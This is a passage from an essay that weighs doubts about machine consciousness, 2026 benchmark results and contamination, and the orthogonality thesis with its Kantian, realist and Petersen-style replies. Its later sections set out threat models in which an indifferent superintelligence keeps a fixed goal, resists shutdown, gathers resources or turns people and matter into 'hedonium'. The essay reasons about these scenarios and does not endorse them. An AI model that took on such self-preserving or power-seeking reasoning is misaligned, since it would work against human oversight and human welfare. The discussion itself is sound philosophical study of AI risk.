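Seth thinks only living things can be conscious, though perhaps not all of them are. For him, intelligence is about what a system does, and consciousness is about whether it feels like anything to be that system. He argues against computational functionalism, the view that carrying out the right computation is enough for consciousness.

In a thought experiment by Chalmers, silicon parts that do exactly the same job replace a person's neurons one by one. The person's behaviour never changes, and it would be strange if their experience faded anyway, which suggests that silicon can support experience. Seth replies that no silicon part could do exactly the same job. A computer's software is separate from its hardware, but he doubts that anyone can separate what a brain does from what it is made of. For example, some neurons apparently fire spikes to clear waste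 products from their own metabolism, so a perfect silicon replacement would need a silicon metabolism.

He also argues that time matters to brains in a way it doesn't to programs. A program that paused for a million years between two steps would still perform the same computation, whereas a living cell has to keep itself going from moment to moment. Campero and colleagues see timing as a reason to refine the idea of computation, not to abandon it. In *Defining Biological Naturalism*, a commentary on Seth's article, Kleiner objects that most of the properties Seth discusses may not be unique to living things. Seth says his arguments make computational functionalism less plausible but don't disprove it.

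He nevertheless writes in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* (2026) that today's AI systems are arguably intelligent already, at least in some ways, and will surely get smarter.

### Limits on ability and limits on experience

Campero and colleagues sort fourteen objections to conscious digital machines by whether they concern a system's input-output behaviour, its internal procedure or its physical make-up. Only three concern behaviour: the argument from Gödel's theorem, Landgrebe and Smith's argument from chaotic systems, and the worry that the necessary computation would take impossibly long.

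One objection about physical make-up comes from integrated information theory. Its supporters think consciousness depends on how strongly a system's parts affect one another as a whole, which they measure as Φ (phi). A network in which signals travel in only one direction has a Φ of zero, so on this theory it isn't conscious. But such a network can reproduce any input-output function, so the theory also implies that an unconscious machine could behave exactly like a conscious one.

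| Critics | What they think digital machines lack | Would this limit what a machine can do? |
|---|---|---|
| Lucas and Penrose | Insight into truths that no program can prove | Yes |
| Landgrebe and Smith | An adequate model of human thought | Yes |
| Dreyfus | Skills that explicit rules can't capture | Only if it works by explicit rules |
| Searle | Understanding | No |
| Block | Experience | No |
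| Supporters of integrated information theory | The right physical connections | No |
| Seth | Life | Not directly |

Seth's entry is less clear-cut because part of his argument concerns function. If silicon can't do exactly what a neuron does, a silicon copy of a brain will behave at least slightly differently from the original. This is a problem for emulation, but not for a machine that isn't designed to copy a brain.

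If certain kinds of thinking require experience, and Seth allows that some may, then denying that digital machines can have experience would imply a limit on their abilities. Each new ability a digital machine gains makes this argument harder to maintain. Either the machine has no experience, so the ability doesn't require it, or the machine does have experience, so digital machines can have it.

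### The 2025 survey on digital minds

In *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025 about computers with subjective experience, which they call digital minds. The participants were 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research or policy, 7 professional forecasters, 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics, and 4 people who claimed no specific expertise.

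In Caviola and Saad's survey, the median estimates were a 90% chance that digital minds are possible in principle and a 73% chance that somebody will eventually create one. The median chance of this happening by 2030 was 20%, rising to 50% by 2050 and 65% by 2100. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably contains too many people who find digital minds plausible or important. Estimates also varied by group, with a median for 2040 of about 50% among digital-minds researchers and 15% among the seven forecasters.

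Caviola and Saad defined AGI as AI that matches or outperforms humans at almost all economically valuable tasks, and 89% of participants thought digital minds were unlikely to arrive before it. Few of them, then, thought machines must be capable of experience before they can do most human work, though some may have answered this way because they expected AGI very soon. Participants thought brain simulations were the most likely kind of computer system to be capable of experience, but they expected the first digital minds to come from machine learning.

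Experts disagree even more about large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In *From cacophony to hierarchy*, Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), including Seth, built a statistical model that combines evidence about a system with the weight someone gives to different theories of consciousness. Depending on the assumptions, the probability that current language models are capable of consciousness ranged from below 1% to about 80%. They stress that this range shows how much the assumptions matter and isn't an empirical estimate. They also point out that many features associated with consciousness resemble those that general intelligence needs, so on some theories more capable systems will be stronger candidates for consciousness.

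### What current systems can do

The leading AI systems of 2026 are digital neural networks trained on huge amounts of data. Their units derive from McCulloch and Pitts's simplified neurons, but nobody built the systems from a map of a brain. They are therefore a test of how much intellectual work a digital machine can do without copying a brain.

One measure is FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. When its hardest part, Tier 4, appeared in July 2025, the best system solved about 5% of the 50 problems. In September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%. The scores come from different versions of the test, because Epoch corrected errors in Tier 4 and reissued it with 43 problems in June. But the corrections can't explain much of the rise. Even if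 half the original problems had been unanswerable, the best system in 2025 would have solved only about 10% of the rest.

ARC-AGI-3 tests players on small games without instructions, so they have to discover the rules and the aim by trial and error. Humans can solve all of the games. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best AI score was 0.5%. Less than six months later, the foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that Astra scored 62.7% with the same harness, the software that connects the AI system to the game. With a second harness, which used OpenAI's own features for managing what the system keeps in view, Astra scored 99.9%. The foundation treats 62.7% as the fair comparison and doesn't claim that Astra has reached human-level general intelligence.

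METR estimates an AI system's "time horizon", the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. METR's figure was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, about three and a half hours for GPT-5 in 2025, and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. For an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, METR gave only a lower limit of 16 hours. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) that its present tasks can't measure longer horizons reliably, and a correction in March 2026 cut some recent figures by up to a fifth. The growth is far too large for an error of that size to explain, but the latest values are very uncertain. A system with a 12-hour horizon also still fails at half of all 12-hour tasks.

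### Landgrebe and Smith on contaminated tests

In their October 2026 paper, Landgrebe and Smith argue that rising scores largely reflect developers' growing skill at raising them. They cite Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. This happens most simply through contamination, when test questions and their answers end up in a system's training data. The system can then repeat the answers, much as Block's machine would.

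Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether AI systems can fix real bugs in open-source software. The best systems scored nearly 80%, but in February 2026 OpenAI said it would stop reporting scores on the test. Its staff had examined 138 problems that a strong model did not consistently solve, and found that 59.4% had serious flaws, including tests that rejected correct solutions. They also found that leading models from several developers could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory.

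Memorised solutions make a system look better than it is, while tests that reject correct solutions make it look worse. The 138 problems were 27.6% of the benchmark, so the flawed ones make up about 16% of it. If every flaw blocked correct answers, an expert programmer who had never seen the official solutions would score about 84%. The audit is a good reason to distrust SWE-bench Verified, but it doesn't show how capable the systems are.

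Landgrebe and Smith also point to SWE-bench Pro, a test designed to limit contamination. Leading models scored roughly 23% on it when it came out in 2025, while comparable models scored over 70% on SWE-bench Verified. They acknowledge that Pro's longer, harder tasks explain part of this gap. Two of their other examples are more troubling. Some commercial models could guess a wrong option that researchers had hidden from a multiple-choice question, which is hard to explain unless the question was in their training data. On Chatbot Arena, where the public chooses between two anonymous replies, some companies privately tested many versions of a model and published only the best result.

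Contamination is a much less likely explanation for the ARC-AGI-3 result, because the foundation scores systems on unpublished games. Developers can still train their systems on similar games, so the result may exaggerate how well Astra handles novelty in general. FrontierMath is less secure, since OpenAI helped pay for it and has had access to many of its problems. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis announced in November can't be a memorised answer, because there was no earlier proof to train Claude on. However, a professional mathematician worked on it with Claude, so it doesn't show what Claude could have done alone.

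Landgrebe and Smith predict that tests with new, withheld material will show machines failing at anything absent from their training data. Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3, which came five weeks before they published this, is hard to reconcile with the prediction, and they don't discuss it. They concede that faulty benchmarks don't prove AGI impossible, and that AI systems have made measurable, though more modest, progress on tests that resist contamination.

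### Whether AI research speeds itself up

AI research is the ability that matters most to the singularity, because better AI researchers could build better AI. It also has few fixed answers to memorise. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the original papers rejected both results. A repeat of one study with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave a similar outcome. Two cases are very few, and both systems are older than Astra, but the results show that a system can carry out experiments competently without producing research that experts accept.

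In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. These figures should be treated with some caution because they are based on ratings by Anthropic's own models. The company also said it had found no sustained doubling in the pace of its research.

Automating a large share of the work can speed it up only slightly. Suppose the percentages measure working time, Claude does its 26% instantly, and everything else takes as long as before. The whole job then takes 74% of the original time, so it is only about 1.35 times as fast. To double the speed, Claude would have to do half the work instantly. In practice, Claude may also speed up work that people lead, but any step that still has to wait for a person delays the whole job.

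METR's November estimate of a speed-up for Anthropic's models is better evidence of a loop, although it concerns scores on certain tests, not the pace of research as a whole. So there are signs that AI is helping to improve AI, but not yet that each gain brings a proportionate gain in the next generation, as Good's intelligence explosion requires.

### No single ladder

The uneven results support Riemer and Peter's objection that humans and machines don't fall on a single scale. A system that solves Tier 4 mathematics problems but can't produce an acceptable research paper doesn't rank clearly above or below a graduate student.

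Chalmers's argument doesn't depend on the ladder, since an explosion could start from a narrower ability such as programming. Other abilities that people care about, such as a particular kind of reasoning, would explode too if large enough gains in programming always brought at least a certain small gain in them. Machines good at programming wouldn't need those abilities themselves, as long as they could design machines that had them.

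But each of those abilities then needs its own evidence. An explosion in programming ability might greatly improve mathematical ability but improve practical judgement far less. The resulting system could change the world without being a superintelligence, which has to outperform people in almost every domain.

### Which versions of the first doubt survive

The results of 2026 count most heavily against the idea that digital machines cannot do difficult intellectual work. Anyone who thinks that advanced mathematics, or learning the rules of an unfamiliar game, depends on analogue signals or living tissue now has to explain how a machine that rounds every number can do these things so well. Landgrebe and Smith's premise that engineers can reach human-level intelligence only by emulating the human brain also looks much weaker, though no machine yet matches people in every area.

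None of these systems is a copy of a brain, so their performance is not evidence against the claim that nobody can copy one. Astra's scores therefore give people no reason to expect that they could live on as uploads. The scores also don't count against Searle's, Block's and Seth's arguments about understanding and experience, which all allow that a machine might give excellent answers.

Critics can also argue that some human abilities will remain out of reach for machines. Landgrebe and Smith now emphasise practical intelligence, the largely unconscious know-how behind everyday action, and say that nobody could ever collect suitable data to train a machine in it. Driving, LeCun's example, is still hard for machines. But a machine that drove badly could still be better than people at designing machines. To rule out Good's intelligence explosion, critics need to identify an ability that AI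 research requires and that machines can't acquire. The results that the NeurIPS authors rejected suggest that current systems lack some ability that AI research requires, but not that future systems always will.

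## Whether intelligence brings concern for humans with it

The objection about motives is that intelligence helps an agent get what it wants but needn't affect what it wants. If so, a machine could surpass people in every kind of reasoning and still care nothing for them. Someone might instead expect a superintelligence to be kind, reasoning that a mind better than any human's at everything else would be better at ethics too.

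### Concern for others as a product of evolution

The simplest reason for the doubt is that human concern for others evolved. Children are helpless for years, and parents who neglected them left fewer descendants. People also lived in small groups, where a known cheat could expect little help. Natural selection therefore favoured people who loved their children, stood by their companions and minded what others thought of them. An AI has no such ancestry, and the computer scientist Anthony Berglas argued in *Artificial Intelligence Will Kill Our Grandchildren* (2008) that evolution gives it no direct motive to be friendly to people.

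In an essay of the same year, Eliezer Yudkowsky illustrated how easily people forget this with the covers of old science fiction magazines, which sometimes showed a bug-eyed alien carrying off a woman in a torn dress. Her attractiveness depends on the evolved tastes of whoever is looking, and an alien would have different tastes. The artists seem to have treated it as a property of the woman herself, which any creature would notice. People who assume that any intelligent machine would find human life precious may be making the same mistake.

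Bostrom (2012), who quotes this passage in *The Superintelligent Will*, thinks an AI could be far stranger than an alien. An alien would have evolved, so it might well care about food, injury and offspring. If its species were social, it might also feel loyalty to its group and resent those who didn't do their share. An artificial mind needn't care about any of these things, and its only goal might be to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

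The evolutionary argument also counts against the common fear that humans will one day live at the mercy of AI, as gorillas live at the mercy of humans despite being stronger. *The selfish machine* replies that natural selection shaped both humans and gorillas, whereas an AI that didn't evolve might have no wish to dominate anyone, and might even sit idle. Hibbard (2005) drew hope from the same contrast, arguing in *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines* that people can design the motives of their machines, even though they have to accept the competitive motives that humans evolved with.

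The philosopher Maarten Boudry argues in *What Does AI Want?* that AI systems lack the self-interest found in nature. Genes can be said to have interests because their effects determine how common they become in later generations. A chatbot gains nothing comparable by deceiving a user, since the deception doesn't produce more chatbots like it. This is less clear than Boudry suggests, because companies keep developing the systems that customers like, even if customers like them because they were deceived. Chalmers also warns that if builders used artificial evolution, systems selected for reproducing themselves would not be especially likely to defer to another species.

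The argument from origins therefore removes one reason to expect kindness and one reason to expect hostility, which leaves indifference as a serious possibility. An indifferent machine could still be dangerous, because it might harm people as a side effect of pursuing something else. But although evolution gave humans their concern for one another, engineers might be able to produce something similar by other means.

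### Emulated humans and other machines

Whether a machine cares about humans may depend on how people build it. Chalmers contrasts human-based AI, which starts from an emulated or enhanced human being, with AI that people design in some other way. An emulation of a nurse who loves her daughter would presumably love the daughter too. Its basic values would probably be the same as the nurse's, though its other values might shift with its circumstances. For instance, if it valued its own survival as much as she values hers, it might come to care more about emulations than about people with bodies.

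That doesn't guarantee good behaviour, since an emulation of a cruel person would presumably be cruel. Chalmers argues that people at least understand such faults well. Bostrom is more cautious, because copying a mind or later making it more intelligent could corrupt its values. A small error in the copy might damage the nurse's patience while leaving her medical knowledge intact.

An AI that isn't an emulation of a human brain does not inherit a human character. If programmers write its goals directly, it has the goals they wrote, including any mistakes. If it gets its goals through learning or artificial evolution, its makers control them only indirectly, through the examples they choose and the behaviour they reward. These approaches are far ahead of brain emulation at present. Emulations are the AI systems most likely to have human values, but nobody has emulated even a worm's brain.

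### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom turned the doubt about motives into a general claim, the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal, meaning a goal an agent pursues for its own sake. "Orthogonal" means at right angles, like east and north on a map. Bostrom thinks nobody can infer an agent's final goals from its intelligence, just as nobody can infer how far north a town lies from how far east it is.

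His argument depends on what he means by intelligence, which is roughly skill at prediction, planning and working out how to achieve an end. It runs:

1. Intelligence is skill at finding effective means to an end.
2. An agent can use this skill in the service of any end.
3. So having more of the skill doesn't commit an agent to any particular end.

The word "almost" in the thesis allows for some exceptions. A very simple system might lack the memory to hold a complicated goal. An intelligent agent that urgently wanted to be stupid and could alter itself probably wouldn't stay intelligent for long. Neither exception is a reason to expect a very intelligent agent to care about people.

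The thesis has a precursor in the work of the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, who held that beliefs alone can't move anyone to act. Somebody who believes the kettle has boiled will get up only if they also want tea, or something else that getting up would achieve. On this view, a machine could learn every fact about human suffering and still do nothing about it, because no belief would give it the desire to help.

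### One planner with two goals

Suppose an AI has to choose one of three power schemes for a valley, each of which might fail and produce no electricity. Builders would have to clear any homes in the way before starting work, so the residents would lose them even if the scheme failed.

| Plan | Chance of success | Yearly output if it succeeds | Expected yearly output | People who lose their homes |
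|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large dam | 80% | 500 gigawatt-hours | 400 gigawatt-hours | 2,000 |
| Small dam | 90% | 200 gigawatt-hours | 180 gigawatt-hours | 100 |
| Wind farm | 95% | 100 gigawatt-hours | 95 gigawatt-hours | 0 |

A planner of the kind described in textbooks of decision theory gives each plan the score

Σ P(outcome) × U(outcome),

where P is the probability of an outcome under that plan, U measures how well the outcome serves the planner's goal, and Σ means adding up over all the outcomes. If the goal is to produce electricity, U is the number of gigawatt-hours. The large dam scores 0.8 × 500 + 0.2 × 0 = 400, so it comes first and the wind farm comes last. If the goal is to keep people in their homes, U is minus the number who lose them. The wind farm now scores 0 and comes first, while the large dam scores −2,000 and comes last.

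The two rankings are opposites, but the planner is equally competent in both cases, because it uses the same forecasts and arithmetic and only U has changed. If engineers made it more intelligent, it might notice that a taller dam would produce an expected 600 gigawatt-hours and flood 5,000 people out of their homes. It would rank this new plan highest under the first goal and lowest under the second. It might also learn to predict exactly how unhappy the families would be. A planner with the electricity goal would use that prediction to work out how long protests might delay the dam, but the unhappiness itself wouldn't lower the dam's score.

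This example makes a large assumption, that the planner keeps its goal separate from its knowledge. Chalmers calls such designs Humean. He thinks they are certainly possible, at least in limited systems, but he doesn't find it obvious that every AI would have such a design, that humans do, or that it is an effective way to build AI. If a mind's goals were not separate from its knowledge, learning more might change what it wanted, though not necessarily in humanity's favour.

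### Possible minds and likely minds

The orthogonality thesis is about which kinds of mind could exist, not which ones people will build. Bostrom says in a footnote that although the combinations of intelligence and goals are logically possible, it may not be easy in practice to give a superintelligence whatever goal its makers want. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that discussions of AI risk slide from the claim that a hostile superintelligence is possible to the much stronger claim that one is likely.

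Only a tiny fraction of the goals an agent could have involve human welfare, but this doesn't show that a superintelligence would almost certainly have some other goal, because nobody picks an AI's goals at random. Similarly, bricklayers usually produce houses even though most ways to arrange ten thousand bricks don't make one. People who build AI usually want it to be useful to somebody, which makes some goals much more likely than others.

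It is far from clear that anyone knows how to make a superintelligence care about people. Bostrom thinks it would be easier to build an AI with a simple goal, such as calculating the digits of π, than one with human-like values. That seems right if programmers have to write the goal down, but it is less obvious for a system that learns from enormous quantities of human writing, because it can encounter kindness there without anyone having to define it.

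The thesis therefore defeats the argument that a superintelligence must care about people because it is so intelligent, but it doesn't show that a superintelligence won't care. Whether it cares depends on whether its makers succeed in giving it good values. Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) had already said that they would choose its original motives. If the thesis is false, their success might matter less, because the machine could develop good values on its own.

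### Kant and the fully rational agent

The best-known reason to reject the thesis comes from Immanuel Kant, who held that morality is part of being rational. In one of his examples, a man who needs money considers borrowing it with a promise to repay, though he knows that he can't. If everyone in difficulty made such promises, nobody would believe them, and his own would get him nothing. Kant concluded that the man can't rationally want everyone to act on his principle, and that this makes the false promise wrong. A Kantian could apply the idea to AI as follows:

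1. A superintelligence would be fully rational.
2. A fully rational agent acts only on principles that it could want everyone to act on.
3. An agent that acts only on such principles is moral.
4. So a superintelligence would be moral.

Chalmers points out that if this is right, an intelligence explosion would also bring a "morality explosion". The machines might reject the values their makers gave them as irrational. That would be bad for anyone hoping to control later generations of machines, but good if the new values were better.

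A follower of Hume would dispute step 2. The borrower wants other people to keep their promises while he breaks his, which is selfish but consistent. *Superintelligence as superethical* (Petersen, 2016) cites a similar reply by the philosopher Allan Gibbard to Christine Korsgaard, a modern defender of Kant. Gibbard imagined a coherent version of the Roman emperor Caligula, who wants as much suffering in the world as possible and plans accordingly. His aims are monstrous, but it's hard to find a contradiction in them.

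A Kantian can answer that rationality requires more than consistency. The philosopher Derek Parfit defended this idea with the example of a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures, except those that will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over mild pain on Wednesday. He has no false beliefs, and when Tuesday arrives he minds the pain as much as anyone. Parfit thought the man's preference was irrational in itself. If so, perhaps a preference for paperclips over people is too.

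Bostrom can accept all this, because his thesis is about intelligence and not about rationality in Parfit's sense. Parfit's man might be very good at planning, even when his plan is to have painful operations on Tuesdays. If full rationality includes a sensitivity to the right reasons, then step 1 becomes doubtful, since a machine might be superb at prediction and planning, and just as powerful, without being fully rational. Chalmers leans towards Hume, though he isn't certain, and he notes that the old dispute between Hume and Kant could have enormous practical consequences.

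### Two senses of "intelligence"

The philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, think Bostrom's narrow definition creates a problem for him. They reconstruct the usual argument for danger from AI like this:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. So superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity.

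Müller and Cannon suspect that the argument uses "intelligence" in two senses. In the first premise, it means general intelligence, the whole range of human mental abilities and more. In the second, it means instrumental intelligence, the skill of achieving whatever goal one has. If the word changes meaning between the premises, the conclusion doesn't follow.

Müller and Cannon then try to repair the argument by using a single meaning of "intelligence" throughout. If both premises are about instrumental intelligence, the machine may not be dangerous enough for the argument to work. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go better than any human, threatens nobody because it deals only with the game. To become a threat, it would have to realise that people can switch it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent to lose. But they ask why a program that could realise these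 things wouldn't also realise that some things matter more than winning at Go.

The other repair is to use general intelligence in both premises. They think this leaves the second premise unsupported, because people with general intelligence can reflect on their goals and sometimes change them. Someone brought up to count grains of sand could come to see that as a waste of a life. A superintelligence should be better at this kind of reflection than people are.

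The mathematician Olle Häggström replied within months in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021). He agrees that a superintelligence could reflect on its goals but doubts that it would usually change them. Suppose an AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible considers whether protecting ecosystems would be a better goal. Since it hasn't changed its goal yet, it judges "better" by the number of paperclips. Switching to ecosystems would almost always mean fewer paperclips, so it keeps its goal.

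Häggström allows for special cases in which an AI would rewrite its own goal. A more powerful AI might threaten to destroy every paperclip it found unless the first AI adopted ecosystem protection as its goal, and promise to maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if it did. The first AI would agree, but for the sake of the paperclips.

He also separates two meanings of a thought being "accessible" to a machine. The machine may be able to consider the thought, or it may also be able to conclude that the thought is true. A superintelligence could consider any thought a person can, but it won't conclude that the moon is made of green cheese, because it's too intelligent to believe something false. If "killing all humans is bad" means only that killing them would lead to fewer victories at Go, the Go machine may reject that claim as false too.

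This last step is too easy, because Müller and Cannon aren't talking about Go when they call killing bad. Häggström sees this problem and considers whether there are moral truths that don't depend on anyone's goals. But Müller and Cannon's question about where the machine's realisations would stop has a simpler answer. One of the thoughts they think it would be denied is that stabbing a human hurts them and should therefore be avoided. A superintelligence would know that stabbing hurts, if only because injury makes an opponent play worse, but the conclusion that stabbing should be avoided follows only for someone who cares about the human's pain, or about something that depends on it.

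Their own example of widening one's view supports this answer. An adult playing chess with a small child may decide that enjoyment matters more than winning, and let the child win. The adult needs to care about the child to do this, but doesn't need any special power of reasoning. When people revise their goals, they usually judge one thing they care about by others. A machine with only one final goal would have no other goal to judge it by.

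The reply is weaker for a machine with many vague goals. Häggström suggests that humans change their aims so readily partly because they don't know exactly what they want, and an AI might be in the same position. He credits the researcher Stuart Armstrong with the idea that an agent's goals could change as it reflects on them until they settle into one of several stable sets. If there were only a few such sets, makers wouldn't be free to give a superintelligence any goal they liked, but they could try to give it starting goals that would develop into a good set. Nobody has shown that reflection always leads to concern for people, or that it never does.

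Müller and Cannon still think that highly capable AI with only instrumental intelligence could cause great damage if people designed or used it badly. Their charge exposes a gap in the argument that superintelligence is dangerous, but Häggström's reply largely fills it, provided that no moral truth can motivate an agent regardless of its goals.

### Knowing what is right and doing it

Moral realists believe that there are such truths, and that some acts are wrong whatever anyone thinks or wants. If killing people is wrong in this sense, a superintelligence might discover the fact and stop. Häggström lists what would have to be true for this to work:

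1. There is an objectively true morality.
2. Any sufficiently intelligent agent can find out what it is.
3. Any sufficiently intelligent agent that knows what it is will act on it.

He calls the combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order" because philosophers dispute every part of it. Realism alone isn't enough, since moral truths might be impossible to discover, or a machine might discover them and carry on as before. For example, the Go machine could work out that killing everyone would break the Ten Commandments and still have no reason to care, just as an atheist historian can say which acts break the commandments without feeling bound by them.

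The third condition is a strong form of internalism, the view that sincerely judging an act to be right involves some motivation to do it. In a survey of professional philosophers published in 2014, David Bourget and David Chalmers found that 56% accepted or leaned towards moral realism, but only 35% towards internalism. Even most internalists wouldn't accept the third condition. A smoker who judges that he ought to stop may feel some pull to do so and light another cigarette anyway. If moral knowledge brings only a small pull, a machine's powerful desire for paperclips would override it.

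Bostrom uses this point to argue that the orthogonality thesis can hold even if Hume was wrong and some beliefs can motivate by themselves. He also argues that a machine might be extremely intelligent without ever acquiring such beliefs. Or its mind might be so alien that it had nothing much like beliefs and desires, though it still steered events towards some result.

His second defence is hard to reconcile with the usual idea of a superintelligence as outperforming people in almost every domain. Ethics seems to be one of those domains, and Bostrom himself wrote in 2003 that a superintelligence could easily surpass humans in the quality of its moral thinking, so far as ethics is a matter of thinking. A machine that was better at moral philosophy than any philosopher could hardly be ignorant of moral truths that philosophers know. The defence from overriding desires is more convincing, because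 it is compatible with the machine fully understanding morality.

Häggström is sceptical about the Tall Order but doesn't rule it out. He accepts that it would defeat most of his reply to Müller and Cannon, and that his reply was partly circular because he assumed that a superintelligence can have a fixed final goal such as making paperclips, which a defender of the Tall Order would deny. He concludes that the possibility lowers the risk of catastrophe without removing it. In 2021 he put the risk to humanity's existence from AI over the next hundred years at around 10%.

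### Petersen's route to an ethical superintelligence

Steve Petersen, a philosopher at Niagara University, looks for a way to reach ethics without assuming that moral truths exist. He builds his argument from ideas that Bostrom accepts, and it starts with the difficulty of saying what a paperclip is. Do staples count? Does a clip 20 nanometres long count, or one so flimsy that it snaps at the first touch? What if there is no paper left to clip, because the machine has turned it all into paperclips? No programmer could settle every such question in advance. The argument continues:

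1. Programmers can't write out a complicated goal in full, so a superintelligence with such a goal has to learn what the goal is.
2. It can learn this only by making its beliefs and aims fit together into a coherent whole.
3. A coherent agent has to cooperate with its own future selves.
4. For software, there's no sharp line between a future self and a separate successor with the same purpose.
5. The same is true looking backwards, so the machine's human designers are its predecessors, and their intentions help to determine its goal.
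6. The designers' goals are connected to other people's in the same way, so the machine has to find a coherent way to take account of everyone's goals.

Petersen thinks the kind of reasoning in step 6 is plausibly the same thing as ethical reasoning. If so, a superintelligence would be exceptionally good at it, and therefore "superethical". Even a paperclip machine would work out why its designers wanted paperclips and make only useful ones.

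Steps 1 and 2 have to overcome what Petersen calls Hume's dilemma. If a machine changes its final goal for a reason, whatever supplied the reason was its real final goal all along. If it changes the goal for no reason, it hasn't learned anything. Petersen answers that coherence can guide a change without being a goal itself. When Scrooge, the miser in Dickens's *A Christmas Carol*, comes to prefer good company to money, people think that he has improved his values, not just that he has found a better way to satisfy the old ones.

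For step 3, Petersen returns to Parfit's man who ignores future Tuesdays. The philosopher Sharon Street described a similar woman, Hortense, who books painful surgery for a Tuesday to save a little on the anaesthetic. She knows that on the day she will be horrified and cancel, so she might have to hire thugs to drag her to the hospital. Because Hortense's present and future selves work against each other, Petersen thinks she fails even by Bostrom's standard, which gives an agent good reason to make sure that its future self shares its goals.

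This is a fair criticism of Hortense, but it doesn't apply to a machine whose goal is the same every day. Gibbard's Caligula wants suffering as much on Tuesdays as on any other day, so he never has to work against his own plans.

Steps 4 to 6 are the weakest. Petersen takes from Bostrom the idea that software agents, which can copy and merge themselves, might be easier to tell apart by their final values than by their bodies or memories. By that standard, a copy of the paperclip machine that still wants paperclips counts as the same agent, and people who want other things are not part of it. Petersen answers that while the machine is still working out its goal, there is no fact yet about who shares it. But this gives the machine no reason to include people rather than exclude them.

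Two things can be different even if there is no sharp line between them. No particular day separates childhood from adulthood, but a five-year-old is not an adult. An agent can also know what its makers intended without adopting their intentions. A daughter whose parents had her so that somebody would take over the farm may understand their reasons completely and still become a dentist.

Petersen's argument works better for a machine that engineers built to treat people's intentions as evidence about its goal. In one such design, which Bostrom discusses, the machine considers many possible goals, estimates how likely each is to be the right one, and chooses actions that do well on average, weighted by those estimates. But the designers have to specify what makes a goal "the right one", and Petersen admits that how to do this is a mystery. If they succeeded, the machine's concern for people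 would come from their design and not simply from its intelligence.

He also admits that the argument might not apply to a machine with a very simple goal. Engineers might specify one exact shape and alloy for the paperclips, leaving the machine nothing to learn about its goal. Overall, he gives about a 30% chance that superintelligences would automatically be ethical. Arguments with many plausible steps often end up with a probability like this. For example, six independent claims that are each 82% likely to be true have only about a 30% chance of all being true.

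### Whether a moral superintelligence would favour humans

Even if Kant, the moral realists or Petersen were right and every superintelligence was moral, people would still need to know what morality required of it. Chalmers warns that if an AI valued human existence only because it valued all conscious or intelligent life, humanity's chances of survival would be "at best unclear".

Humans may be an inefficient way to produce whatever the machine values. If one power station could either keep 1,000 people in comfort or run 100,000 equally happy digital minds, a machine that wanted the greatest total happiness, no matter whose, would choose the digital minds. Häggström cites an extreme version from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). If hedonistic utilitarianism is true, so that only pleasure and suffering count, a moral machine would have strong reason to turn all the matter it could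 reach into "hedonium", the arrangement that produces the most pleasure per kilogram each second. The machine would take human brains apart too, because they are nowhere near that arrangement.

Other moral views could also count against humanity. Chalmers says there is a case that replacing humans with machines would be objectively good, if the value of a life depends on its intelligence and complexity. Müller and Cannon think there are some arguments that human extinction would be ethically the best outcome, though they don't advocate extinction and say it might not involve harming anyone. They add that "risk" would be an odd word for the result if a superintelligence reached that conclusion by sound reasoning.

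Bostrom suggested a compromise for the case in which people could still choose the machine's values. The machine would maximise pleasure by converting almost the whole accessible universe, about a hundred billion galaxies, into hedonium, but would leave the Milky Way for humans and other animals, who could flourish there for billions of years. A machine that was already a strict hedonistic utilitarian would reject this compromise, because it could produce more pleasure by converting the Milky Way as well.

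Some moralities would protect people much better. Kant held that nobody may treat a rational being merely as a means, and a machine that followed him couldn't kill humans to make room for happier minds. Many people also believe in a right to life that no gain in total happiness can outweigh. The hopeful argument therefore requires, besides Häggström's three conditions, that the true morality is one of these.

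Even then, the machine might treat humans fairly without favouring them. If eight billion people and a trillion digital minds were each entitled to an equal share of the world's resources, humanity as a whole would receive about 0.8%.

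## How indifference could turn into harm

A machine that doesn't care about people has no reason to either protect or hurt them. If its only goal is to count the sand on Boracay, killing the island's residents doesn't in itself achieve that goal. People who argue that such a machine would be dangerous therefore have to explain how indifference could lead to harm. They usually say that hurting people, or taking what they need, could help the machine achieve an unrelated goal. Similarly, a farmer ploughing a field destroys the nests of mice without bearing them a grudge.

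Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals would share certain instrumental goals, such as staying in existence and gathering resources, because these are useful for achieving a great many things. If so, people can predict something about a superintelligence without knowing its final goals.

### Omohundro's chess robot

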